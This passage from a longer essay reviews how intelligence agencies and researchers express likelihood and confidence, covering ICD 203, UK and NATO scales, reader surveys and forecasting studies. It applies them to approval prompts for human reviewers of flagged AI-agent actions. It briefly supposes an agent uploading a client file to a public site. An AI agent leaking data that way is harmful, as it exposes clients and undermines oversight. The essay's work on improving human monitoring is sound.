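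Demand for numerical estimates was weak elsewhere too. None of the 97 producers and readers of intelligence interviewed for a 1977 study mentioned the numerical experiments as an example to follow. They seemed satisfied with "probably" and "likely", even though these words meant different things to different people. Several DIA analysts worried that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement. One CIA analyst took a course on statistical methods and returned to colleagues who had no interest in using them.

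These reasons don't show whether percentages helped or misled readers. The trial is better evidence that institutions need someone to maintain a display of uncertainty, train people to use it and track its accuracy.

### The present rules

The flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes renewed attention to how analysts express doubt. According to the National Intelligence University, the estimate stated confidence levels without explaining them. In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring proper analytic standards, which led to Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The directive requires analysts to state likelihood and confidence in separate sentences.

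The directive has seven bands of likelihood: "almost no chance" (1–5%), "very unlikely" (5–20%), "unlikely" (20–45%), "roughly even chance" (45–55%), "likely" (55–80%), "very likely" (80–95%) and "almost certain" (95–99%). A second set of terms, running from "remote" to "nearly certain", covers the same bands. Analysts who mix the two sets must include a note saying that the terms are equivalent. The bands date from the 2015 version, and later amendments did not change them.

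The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) also has seven bands, with gaps between them: "remote chance" (up to about 5%), "highly unlikely" (10–20%), "unlikely" (25–35%), "realistic possibility" (40% to just under 50%), "likely" or "probable" (55–75%), "highly likely" (80–90%) and "almost certain" (95% and above). The gaps prevent neighbouring phrases from describing the same figure, as they do in the US scale, where 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". But they leave some figures, such as 52%, without a phrase.

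NATO's intelligence doctrine has only five bands, so its "likely" and "unlikely" are broader:

| Term | US | UK | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–75% | 60–90% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 25–35% | 10–40% |

An American who reads in a NATO report that an attack is "unlikely" may assume a 20% to 45% chance when the author meant 10%. NATO calls an 85% chance "likely", while US intelligence calls it "very likely" and British intelligence calls it "highly likely".

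These scales describe how likely an event is, but they don't account for how bad a mistake would be. If the monitor's flags are right 8% of the time, a flagged action is "very unlikely" to be harmful on the US scale and "highly unlikely" on NATO's. On the UK's, 8% falls in a gap between two terms. Both phrases suggest that the reviewer can allow the action, yet 8% is well above a threshold of 2%, so a reviewer using that threshold should stop it. A threshold of 17% lies inside the US "very unlikely" band, so the same phrase would cover some actions that the reviewer should stop and others that the reviewer should allow.

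### Rating the evidence

American analysts may add a confidence level of high, moderate or low, but ICD 203 offers little guidance on choosing one. It mentions the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. The National Intelligence University found that agencies disagreed about the criteria. They all put source quality first, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most reports appeared to default to "moderate", and a rating that hardly varies can't help readers tell strong judgements from weak ones.

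The same paper uses two invented countries to explain why likelihood and confidence are hard to keep apart. It makes sense to write "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" and then state moderate confidence, but not to write "Sylvania almost certainly will invade" and then state low confidence, because weak evidence cannot justify near-certainty. The two measures are distinct, but both depend on the evidence, so putting them in separate sentences does not make them independent. Experiments are needed to show whether the separation helps readers.

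The university's researchers set out four options: write clearer guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it, or do nothing. They wanted any new guidance to go through a trial that could end in rejection, so that it would not become just another in a long series of revisions.

UK analysts follow a more explicit procedure, using an evaluation tool with three categories before they rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. "Information base" covers the sources, "analytical rigour" covers how the analysts examined them, and "complexity and volatility" covers the subject itself, including how fast the situation is changing. Applied to a monitor, these categories would separate problems that need different remedies. For example, the monitor may have received only a file name, it may have received the whole file but scanned it crudely, or the agent it monitors may have been updated yesterday.

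A written statement accompanies the rating, explaining the source of the remaining doubt and, where appropriate, how the analysts could increase their confidence. The statement is probably the most useful part for a reviewer deciding whether to check, because a reason such as "file not opened" suggests what to do next in a way that "low confidence" does not.

ICD 203 requires analysts to set out alternatives, which matters most when the uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would have serious results. Analysts should consider each alternative's likelihood, assumptions and implications, and name indicators that would make it more or less likely. For the agent trying to publish a report, earlier releases on the same public site would indicate that the site is the project's official home. Researchers have directly tested whether formal methods for weighing alternatives improve judgement.

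Two less prominent rules in the directive suit repeated prompts. Analysts must put the main message first. In recurrent products such as daily crisis reports, they should point out any change in their judgements and avoid boilerplate, but they need not confirm what has stayed the same. Many approval prompts instead repeat the same layout whether or not anything unusual has happened.

### Words, numbers or fewer bands

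The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. Readers can look up roughly what each phrase means in the published scale. The scale also makes it harder for analysts to use evasions such as "if X happens, Y might follow", which sound like judgements but give no likelihood.

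The objection to printed figures is weaker for a monitor with a good record. "9 of the last 109 flags" is quantitative data, and translating it into "very unlikely" loses information. But for a new kind of action, the monitor's developer is in much the same position as Kent's board, and the British argument applies.

In 2011 the US National Research Council recommended that analysts attach numerical probabilities to their forecasts whenever possible. As Marchio recounts, the council argued that without them analysts could neither communicate their conclusions clearly nor evaluate their accuracy over time. Forecasts of "70%" are easier to score against what happened than forecasts of "likely", because "likely" covers both 56% and 79%.

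*Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst's article in The Cipher Brief, proposes the opposite reform, with four bands instead of seven. Only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments the analyst wrote or edited used the official framework. The analyst also recalls debates over "likely" or "very likely" that would have made no difference to the customer, and complains that the scale requires people to judge human behaviour in five-point steps.

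That last complaint is overstated, since four of the seven US bands are 15 or 25 points wide. The claim that analysts rarely use the scale is more serious, because if it is true, the scale's careful definitions do readers little good, but it is one person's recollection. Wider bands would also make the problem with thresholds worse. The proposal appears to treat everything below 30% as "unlikely", which would put likelihoods of 1%, 8% and 25% under one word. A strategic reader might not mind, but a reviewer with a threshold of 2% or 17% couldn't tell which side of it the action fell on.

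*From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, 2026) suggests a different simplification. The analyst starts from the base rate for comparable cases, proposes an adjustment based on the evidence in the particular case, and uses analytic confidence to decide how much of that adjustment to keep. Suppose that 8% of similar flags have been right, but details of this case suggest 60%. An analyst with low confidence in those details would stay close to 8%, while one with high confidence would move most of the way to 60%.

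The reader then receives a single probability, which suits somebody with five seconds. It also discourages the common mistake of ignoring the base rate. But the reader can no longer see how good the evidence was. That matters if there is time to check, because opening a file is far more likely to change an estimate based only on the file's name than one based on stronger evidence.

### Reports that rely on AI

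Intelligence services now have to apply these rules to the output of AI systems as well as to human judgement. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how to do so in the UK. The researchers, who work with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, carried out the study for the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for ministers, and the signals agency GCHQ. They gathered views from 30 analysts and other officials in interviews and focus groups, then ran a tabletop exercise on election security in which 16 senior officials responded to invented outputs from a plausible machine-learning classifier.

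The officials scrutinised the AI findings much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why, and they wanted confirmation from sources they could interpret. They would let an AI finding trigger an investigation but would not take high-stakes action on it alone.

The participants' technical knowledge varied widely. A minority asked how the developers had trained and evaluated the model, and the more expert participants dominated parts of the discussion. One of the others admitted knowing too little about AI to feel confident deciding.

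This behaviour is nearly the opposite of approving 97% of prompts. The most likely reasons are the setting and the stakes. The officials had colleagues to consult, a technical expert in the room and a single serious matter to discuss. They also knew that researchers were watching, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge may have affected them. The study deliberately left out operational and tactical decisions, so its findings provide little evidence of how the same people would treat the fortieth alert of an afternoon.

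The researchers mainly propose compressing the technical detail in stages. An analyst starts with several measures of a model, such as its error rates and the origin of its training data, and reduces them to the model's accuracy and its past consistency. The analyst then combines these into one "statistical confidence" rating. That rating helps determine the likelihood phrase and the confidence statement in the final report, which are all the decision-maker sees.

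An expert who does this work in advance clearly helps a hurried reader more than a screen full of error rates does. But a model's overall rating can be a poor guide to a particular case. A monitor can be 99% accurate overall even when only 8% of its flags are correct. The scheme depends on an analyst who notices such differences before choosing the final wording. An approval prompt usually has no analyst, so the software would have to calculate the likelihood that the particular kind of flag is correct, instead of using the model's overall record.

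Hughes and colleagues also warn that errors can build up when one model's output becomes another's input. A monitor takes another model's output as input whenever it relies on an agent's summary of its own actions.

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a senior US government analyst, worked out what a generative AI tool would have to do to meet two of the nine tradecraft standards in ICD 203. The standard on separating evidence from judgement would require the tool to cite its sources, mark what it had taken from them directly, and state its assumptions. The standard on alternatives would require it to offer plausible alternatives to its main judgement and explain why each was less convincing.

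His example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy. The tool should record that the driver went through red lights, drove the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. It should then suggest that these actions might be an attempt to shake off surveillance, and give a source for that interpretation. If it reported only that the suspect drove "evasively", the analyst would have nothing to check. Monitors can make the same mistake by reporting a judgement such as "data theft attempt". A reviewer can compare an observation, such as "uploading clients.csv to a public site", with what they asked the agent to do.

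McMahon thinks AI tools may well be able to meet these requirements, but he sets out criteria rather than test results. He insists that the human analyst remain responsible for the assessment. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive for US intelligence agencies, also holds staff accountable for conclusions they draw with the help of AI, and requires that they be able to challenge, reject or replace its recommendations. Where relevant, agencies must design their AI so that staff can comply with ICD 203.

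The directive also requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. British participants in the CETaS study were less keen on routine labels. They thought a minor use of AI might not be worth mentioning, and one warned that details about a tool could lead decision-makers to give it too much weight. A reviewer looking at an approval prompt already knows that the action comes from an AI system, and needs to know how likely it is to be harmful, which a label of this kind doesn't show.

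Newer commentary focuses more on speed and screens. Edmondson argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms which reward speed and legibility gradually make it harder for analysts to withhold judgement, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief points out that US standards still assume long written reports, so a polished graphic can convey more certainty than the intelligence supports. It recommends showing uncertainty on dashboards through overlays and pop-ups. Both pieces argue from professional experience, and neither measures how readers behave.

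Pop-ups are a form of the layered presentation that Hughes and colleagues recommend, in which everybody gets a plain summary and those who want technical detail can ask for it. This is sensible for a minister with advisers, but a reviewer with five seconds will probably read only the first layer, so that layer has to include anything that could change the decision. Kent's office faced a similar problem when it had to produce tables of largely speculative figures about foreign weapons. The staff feared that somebody would separate the tables from the written warnings, so they printed a notice in red across the tables, stating that the numbers rested on assumptions and that nobody should use them without the full caveats.

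## How readers understand probability words

Kent's "poets" doubted that readers would grasp the exact meaning of a phrase, which a survey can test by asking readers for a number. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports an early survey of 240 US intelligence analysts and 63 officials on policy staffs, who gave the odds they attached to various expressions. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. "Probably" and "unlikely" met this standard, but "possibly" and "serious possibility" did not. Only about half of the analysts came within 10 points of the most common answer for "serious possibility", the phrase that had divided Kent's board.

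The policy staffs tended to give lower figures than the analysts, so they read warnings as slightly weaker than the analysts meant them. The survey was informal, though, and Wark could not rule out that colleagues had compared answers.

### Measuring what a word means to someone

The simplest measure is the reader's best estimate of the number the writer meant. It doesn't show how vague the word is to the reader, so many studies also collect the lowest and highest values the reader thinks the writer could have meant. A reader who takes "likely" to mean "about 70%, but anything from 30% to 95%" has a best estimate inside the US band of 55–80%, but has learned little from the word.

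For *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, could substitute for a probability phrase. Ratings ran from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("absolutely"). One analyst's ratings for a phrase form a curve called a membership function. The curve peaks at the probability that best fits the phrase for that analyst, and its width shows how vague the analyst finds the phrase.

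### Putting the range beside the word

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por showed 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report (*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, 2009). In a sentence about past temperatures, a quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

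Some volunteers saw only the probability words, some also saw the official scale and could reopen it with a button, and others saw a numerical range beside each word in the sentence. In the group that saw the ranges, 41% of best estimates fell outside the official bands, compared with 53% in the other groups.

A later survey collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. People in every sample read the probability words as closer to 50% than the scientists intended, and adding the numerical range helped (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that readers who had to click a link to see the scale did so only one time in eight.

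Wintle and colleagues then tested four ways of presenting the US intelligence scale from ICD 203. They gave 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, eight statements from US intelligence reports. One statement was that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Participants gave a minimum, a best estimate and a maximum for the probability they thought each statement was meant to convey. One group saw the official range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". A second could click a link to the full table, a third could hover over the word to see its range, and a fourth saw only the words.

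To score an answer, the researchers compared the reader's range with the official one. Suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%. The two ranges share the 10 points from 5% to 15%, and together they cover the 19 points from 1% to 20%:

overlap = (15 − 5) ÷ (20 − 1) = 10/19, or 53%

Average overlap was 66% with brackets and 32% with words alone. The hover note (40%) and the linked table (39%) helped little. Only 47% of the people given the link opened the table, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight statements. About 46% of those given the hover note reported using it, even though the researchers had added instructions pointing it out after most people in a pilot missed it.

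Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, argued that this way of scoring was too harsh. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% is within the official range of 55–80%, but scores only 15/25, or 60%, because their range is narrower. Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data, scoring each reader by the share of their own range that lies inside the official one. That reader then scores 100%, and the reader who chose 1–15% for "very unlikely" scores 10/14, or 71%. They also discarded 190 answers in which the minimum was higher than the maximum, whereas Wintle and colleagues had swapped the two numbers.

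| Format | Overlap (Wintle and colleagues) | Overlap (Mandel and Irwin) | Best estimates in the official range (Wintle and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |
| Hover note | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Linked table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Words alone | 32% | 51% | 59% |

All the scores rose, but brackets stayed well ahead and words alone stayed last. Under both measures, "unlikely" was the worst understood of the four words tested. A reader who takes "likely" to mean exactly 56% scores 100% on the newer measure even if the author meant 78%. Neither measure shows whether the reader understood the probability the author meant.

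Approval prompts should not put anything essential behind a link or a hover note. In the experiment, most people who were asked what a word meant didn't look at its definition, even though it was one click away. A reviewer with five seconds will probably look even less often. But the participants had nothing to decide and lost nothing by guessing, whereas someone about to approve a dangerous command has a reason to check. The participants also weren't under time pressure, so the experiment can't show whether a hurried reviewer would take in the text in brackets.

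Mandel and Irwin also hesitate to recommend brackets. In "It is likely [55–80%] that they will attack", the range defines the word "likely", but a reader could easily take it as the analyst's estimate for this attack. The analyst's actual estimate might be 75–85%.

One remedy is to print the estimate for the case at hand beside the phrase. Budescu and colleagues gave some volunteers narrower ranges than the official ones, only five points wide for "very likely". Those volunteers' own ranges for the phrase were about 11 points wide, compared with 23 when volunteers saw the official range. A narrower range would help a reviewer whose decision threshold is 17%, which falls inside the official band for "very unlikely". "Very unlikely (5–10%)" would put the action clearly below the threshold, if the monitor's record supports a range that narrow.

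A probability word may be unnecessary when the screen shows a numerical range. Mandel and Irwin's *Facilitating Sender-Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read a forecast that used a word, a numerical range or both. Both formats with numbers produced better agreement than the word alone, and adding the word to the range did not improve agreement further.

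### Scales built from readers' own usage

Organisations could also change their scales to match what people already think the words mean. Ho and colleagues used two methods to set the boundary between neighbouring phrases. In the first, they plotted everybody's best estimates for the two phrases and put the boundary where the curves crossed. In the second, they averaged people's membership functions, which show how well a phrase fits each probability, and put the boundary where one phrase started to fit better than the other.

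Based on American readers' interpretations of the IPCC's phrases, these methods set the lower bound of "very likely" at 65% or 75%, depending on the method, instead of the IPCC's 90%. In a check against British and Australian readers' answers, about a quarter of best estimates fell within the IPCC's official ranges, and between 40% and 50% fell within the new ones.

The membership method worked best with intelligence analysts. A scale built from the Canadian analysts' ratings matched the readings of 27 British analysts 79% of the time on average, compared with 53% for the US scale and 56% for the scale that British defence intelligence used at the time. For most phrases other than the most extreme ones, the British analysts' readings were closer to the US scale than to the British one.

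These samples are small, and Wintle and colleagues found less need for a new scale. They asked about 800 people what the ICD 203 phrases meant outside any sentence. The answers matched the official ranges reasonably well, although people still read the most extreme phrases as less extreme than intended.

A scale can also score better just by having wider bands. On the new climate scales, "very unlikely" covers 0 to 15%, which may match ordinary usage but is too broad for a threshold of 2%. Adding more words may not help, because the Canadian analysts' curves for "remote chance" and "very unlikely" were practically identical, even though the US scale gives them separate bands. English may not have a common phrase that most readers take to mean 1%. If so, a prompt about a rare harm needs a number.

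### How context changes a word

Ho and colleagues warn that no scale will suit every subject. People may read "unlikely" differently for a side effect of an ordinary painkiller than for a side effect of an experimental treatment for a life-threatening condition. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, therefore separates mild and severe outcomes. It reports that people read "rare" as 10% and "very likely" as 84% on average, with wide variation both between and within studies.

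The perceived base rate of an event also affects how readers interpret a probability word, as van der Bles and colleagues note. A reviewer who has just cleaned up after a leak may read "possible leak" as a higher probability than a colleague who has never seen one. Training does not seem to prevent this. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that weather forecasters, who learn a set number for each phrase, change their interpretations with context just as much as other people do.

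Both effects could lead a reviewer to count the base rate or the severity of the harm twice. A good likelihood estimate already includes the base rate, and the threshold for stopping an action already falls as the potential harm gets worse. If a frightening outcome also makes "possible" sound more probable, the reviewer will stop too many actions. Numbers are less open to this reinterpretation, though people can misjudge them too.

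Vague descriptions of events cause similar trouble. Budescu and colleagues found that people assigned higher probabilities to "likely" in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot and cold nights than in one about a specific rise in sea level. They suspect that the vagueness affected how people read the word, though the sentences also differed in other ways. "Likely to be harmful" is much more open to this problem than "likely to send clients.csv outside the company".

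Readers' opinions can also affect how they interpret a probability word. *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* found that Americans' readings of the climate phrases varied with their ideology and their views on climate change. Adding numbers helped regardless of those views. Wintle and colleagues found no such link between readers' politics and their best estimates for intelligence statements, perhaps because most readers had no strong feelings about the statements.

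Readers respond differently to positive and negative phrases, even when the phrases describe the same probability. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, best estimates varied considerably more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than for "likely" and "very likely". They also describe a study by Teigen and Brun in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of being effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

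Probability phrases work partly as advice. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey implicit recommendations more clearly than they convey probabilities, while numbers do the opposite. A hurried reviewer might welcome advice, but this advice comes from the phrase's positive or negative wording and doesn't account for the consequences of a wrong decision. A developer who wants a monitor's prompt to recommend stopping would do better to print "recommend stopping" next to the likelihood.

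### Words against shading and thickness

Visual marks such as shading might avoid some of these problems, and people may read them faster than text. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested this idea on 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Each participant saw three charts in which lines joined 12 people to a central point, and judged how likely each person was to belong to an insurgent group. One chart labelled the lines with English probability phrases, mostly from the UK scale. Another varied the darkness of the lines, and the third varied their thickness. The researchers did not explain whether a darker or thicker line meant a higher probability.

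Sensitivity measured how closely people's estimates followed the intended probability. A score of 1 is ideal, and 0 means the estimates did not follow it at all. Four lines on each chart were repeats, which showed whether people gave the same answer twice.

| Format | Participants whose estimates rose with the phrase, darkness or thickness | Sensitivity | Same answer on the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
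| Words | 98% | 0.80 | 84% |
| Darkness | 81% | 0.77 | 63% |
| Thickness | 93% | 0.72 | 54% |

Words did significantly better than thickness on sensitivity and repeat answers, but their advantage over darkness on those two measures could be due to chance. About a fifth of participants read darker lines as less likely, so a prompt that used shading would need a key, which takes time to read. Participants could also compare 12 lines side by side on the chart, while a reviewer who sees a single grey bar has nothing to compare it with.

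Participants also seriously misread some probability phrases. Their median reading of "remote chance", which the UK scale reserves for probabilities up to about 5%, was 30%. For "highly unlikely", the next phrase up, it was 10%, so participants tended to read the lowest phrase on the scale as more likely than the one above it. They put "realistic possibility" at 60%, although the UK definition stops just below 50%.

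English was not the participants' first language, but that is probably not the whole explanation. The Canadian and British analysts in Ho and colleagues' study also gave "remote chance" much higher values than the official scales do, averaging 23% and 17% respectively.

Dhami and colleagues did not compare either format with numbers. They also set no time limit and asked for estimates rather than decisions, so their results do not show whether a reviewer could use shading more quickly.

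## Numbers, precision and confidence levels in security decisions

An analyst using the US intelligence scale writes "unlikely" for both a 22% and a 43% chance. This loses useful information only if analysts can tell those probabilities apart. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading intelligence textbook, doubts they can, and asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance except stronger conviction.

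In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. The 1,832 people in the analysis gave percentage answers to 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

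### What rounding costs

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose somebody gives a 60% chance that a president will lose power. If the president loses power, the score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If not, it is (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25. One score is weak evidence of skill, because a good forecaster can be unlucky, but an average over many forecasts is informative.

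The formula also shows what rounding costs. If events with a stated probability r really happen with frequency q, the average score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The first term on the right remains even when the forecast is perfectly calibrated. The second is the penalty for stating r instead of q. Take a monitor whose flags are right 8% of the time, and replace the 8% with the middle of wider and wider bands:

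| What the reader gets | Middle of the band | Average Brier score | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| "8%" | 8% | 0.074 | none |
| "Very unlikely" on the US scale | 12.5% | 0.076 | 3% |
| The lowest of three equal bands | 16.7% | 0.081 | 10% |
| The lower of two equal bands | 25% | 0.103 | 39% |

Friedman and colleagues did the same to the real forecasts. Their two-band version stands for phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that a statement is probably true. The three-band version stands for low, moderate and high confidence, which many analysts appear to use as if they were likelihoods. These are the increases in the Brier score on the median question:

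| Forecasters | US scale (seven bands) | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Superforecasters, the best 2% of participants each year, lost the most accuracy because their numbers contained the most information. Their percentage losses also look large because their original errors were so small, with a median score of 0.032 compared with 0.162 for untrained individuals.

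Rounding to the official US scale reduced most forecasters' accuracy by less than 1%, though the losses were too consistent to be chance. The researchers argue that even small gains are worth having across thousands of intelligence reports. For a reviewer, rounding matters mainly when it moves a likelihood across the decision threshold. With a threshold of 17%, replacing 8% with 12.5% doesn't affect the decision, but replacing it with 25% makes the reviewer stop actions they should allow. With a threshold of 2%, even the official scale is too coarse, because a 1% risk and a 4% risk both become "almost no chance".

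The real losses from words are probably larger than these figures, because the rounding method assumes that every reader takes a word to mean the middle of its band. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, 41% of best estimates fell outside the band when readers saw only the words.

But precise numbers aren't always worth showing. When the researchers rounded forecasts below about 14% to the middle of that range, the median score across all forecasters improved slightly, although the average got worse. Rounding hurt superforecasters' scores more there than in the middle of the scale. So few people seem able to tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk, which a reviewer needs to do when the harm is severe.

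The skill seems to be learnable. People who had taken an hour of training, worked in teams or answered more questions could make finer distinctions, whereas education and numeracy made no clear difference. This is encouraging for Kent's "poets", but all of these forecasters used numbers, so the study doesn't compare them with people who wrote in words. They also made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so they didn't have to decide in seconds.

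### When officials are 90% sure

Printing a precise number doesn't make it accurate. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners at four military colleges. About three-quarters were serving military personnel. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, for a total of 63,130 judgements.

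When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. When they were completely certain, answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. The statements they rated as more likely did tend to be true more often, but their poor calibration outweighed the benefit of this discrimination.

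They tended to err towards believing false statements. To check that the wording of the questions hadn't caused this, Friedman gave random halves of some groups opposite versions of the same question. One half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the reverse. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110% on average, and to more than 100% on 244 of the questions.

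If reviewers share this tendency, the wording of an approval prompt could affect their answers. They might approve more uploads when asked "Is this upload safe?" than when asked "Could this upload leak data?" The survey didn't test prompts, but a developer could easily test them.

Officials who answered with phrases from a US intelligence scale instead of percentages were also overconfident. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, while those they said had a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time, so they too leaned towards believing false statements.

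Reading a short warning about overconfidence improved officials' scores. A random group of 689 officials first read about how overconfident earlier participants had been, which took them two minutes on average. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not read the warning, a modest but reliable improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation. They would still have scored better by answering 50% every time. About nine-tenths of the gain came from expressing less certainty, so there is little sign that the officials got better at telling true statements from false ones. They took the survey straight after the warning, so it is not known how long the effect lasts.

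A survey shows how officials guess when they have no sources to consult, no colleagues to correct them and little reason to try hard. Formal analysis can give quite different results. Friedman cites Mandel and Barnes, who examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. But he argues that quick intuitions matter because officials often must decide under stress and with too little time. For the same reason, the survey is more relevant to a hurried reviewer than a study of carefully edited reports would be.

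His advice to officials is to treat a likely outcome as closer to 60% than 90%, and an unlikely one as closer to 40% than 10%. This is reasonable for statements like those in the survey, but it would be bad advice for a reviewer of AI agents. A reviewer who treated every unlikely harm as a 40% risk would stop nearly every action. When one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer should correct an overconfident estimate by moving it towards that base rate rather than towards 50%.

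### Numbers and risky decisions

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the chance of success was about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. The general who wrote the report later regretted leaving out the figures.

Opponents of numbers fear that a percentage will make a guess look scientific and embolden the decision-maker. The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in 1976, but by 2015 it was telling its analysts that it did not condone using them.

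Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether numbers have this effect. They gave 208 officials at the US National War College three invented proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. A random half saw the likelihoods as words and the rest saw percentages. Everyone rated their support for each action, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales. Another 1,458 people did the same online, and 199 officials at a second military college rated only the hostage rescue.

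Reassuringly, percentages did not make people keener to act. Support for acting fell by 0.45 points among the online participants and from 5.3 to 4.5 among officials at the second college. At the National War College the overall fall was only 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. People who saw percentages were also more willing to wait, with support for waiting rising from 3.1 to 4.1 at the second college.

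More caution is not always better, as the researchers point out, and the percentages may have changed more than the precision. The last column of this table shows how people typically read each word, according to a review by Mosteller and Youtz that the researchers used elsewhere in their analysis:

| Claim in the hostage scenario | Word | Percentage shown | Typical reading of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
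| The hostages are at the compound | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| If so, troops can retrieve them alive | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| ISIS will wound or kill US soldiers | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| The raid will wound or kill civilians | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |
| ISIS will kill the hostages if the raid fails | Almost certainly | 95% | 86% |

Four of the five percentages make the raid look worse than the typical readings of the corresponding words do, and the risk to civilians is more than twice as high. Participants who saw words also saw a seven-step scale, which may have brought their readings closer to the percentages. But part of the fall in support may have come from the percentages describing a more dangerous mission than the words had suggested.

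Percentages also let people combine probabilities. With a 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of retrieving them if they are, the chance of success is 52%. Describing the same two estimates as "likely" and "very likely" makes success sound much more probable than that. The researchers leave open whether people who saw numbers thought harder about the risk or just disliked deciding on the basis of numbers.

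Worryingly, people who had to estimate likelihoods themselves were less accurate with percentages than with words. The War College officials and 1,561 other online participants judged 35 statements about world affairs, using either percentages or a seven-word scale. To make the comparison fair, the researchers converted all the answers into the same seven values before scoring them. Average Brier scores were 14% worse for officials who used percentages than for those who used words, and 11% worse for the online participants. Other ways of converting the words reduced the officials' gap to between 6% and 11%.

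People who used numbers gave more extreme answers. The officials' percentages were 26 points away from 50% on average, compared with 19 points for the words. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the weakest judges, and in the better half of each group there was no reliable difference between the formats. Percentages can make overconfidence worse, but switching to words doesn't remove it, since officials in the later survey were overconfident in both formats.

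For approval prompts, these results support showing numbers to reviewers more than they support asking people to come up with them. Software can calculate a figure such as "9 of the last 109 flags", so nobody has to turn a feeling into a percentage. A developer who writes "90% dangerous" into a rule on intuition is doing the same task that the officials did badly.

### Adding a confidence level

The US rule that keeps likelihood and analytic confidence in separate sentences is useful only if readers know how to use both. A reader who sees "likely, low confidence" should understand that the true probability could lie in a wider range, and should usually be more willing to wait for better evidence.

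In *Probability and confidence*, Duke (2023) found that readers struggle to do this. In her first two experiments, 275 and 796 people read analysts' judgements about three overseas military operations. They estimated the likelihoods and said how strongly they supported approving or delaying each operation. Some saw only words for likelihood and confidence. Others also saw a scale with numerical ranges, a scale whose ranges varied with the analyst's confidence, or a numerical range in the text itself that varied in the same way.

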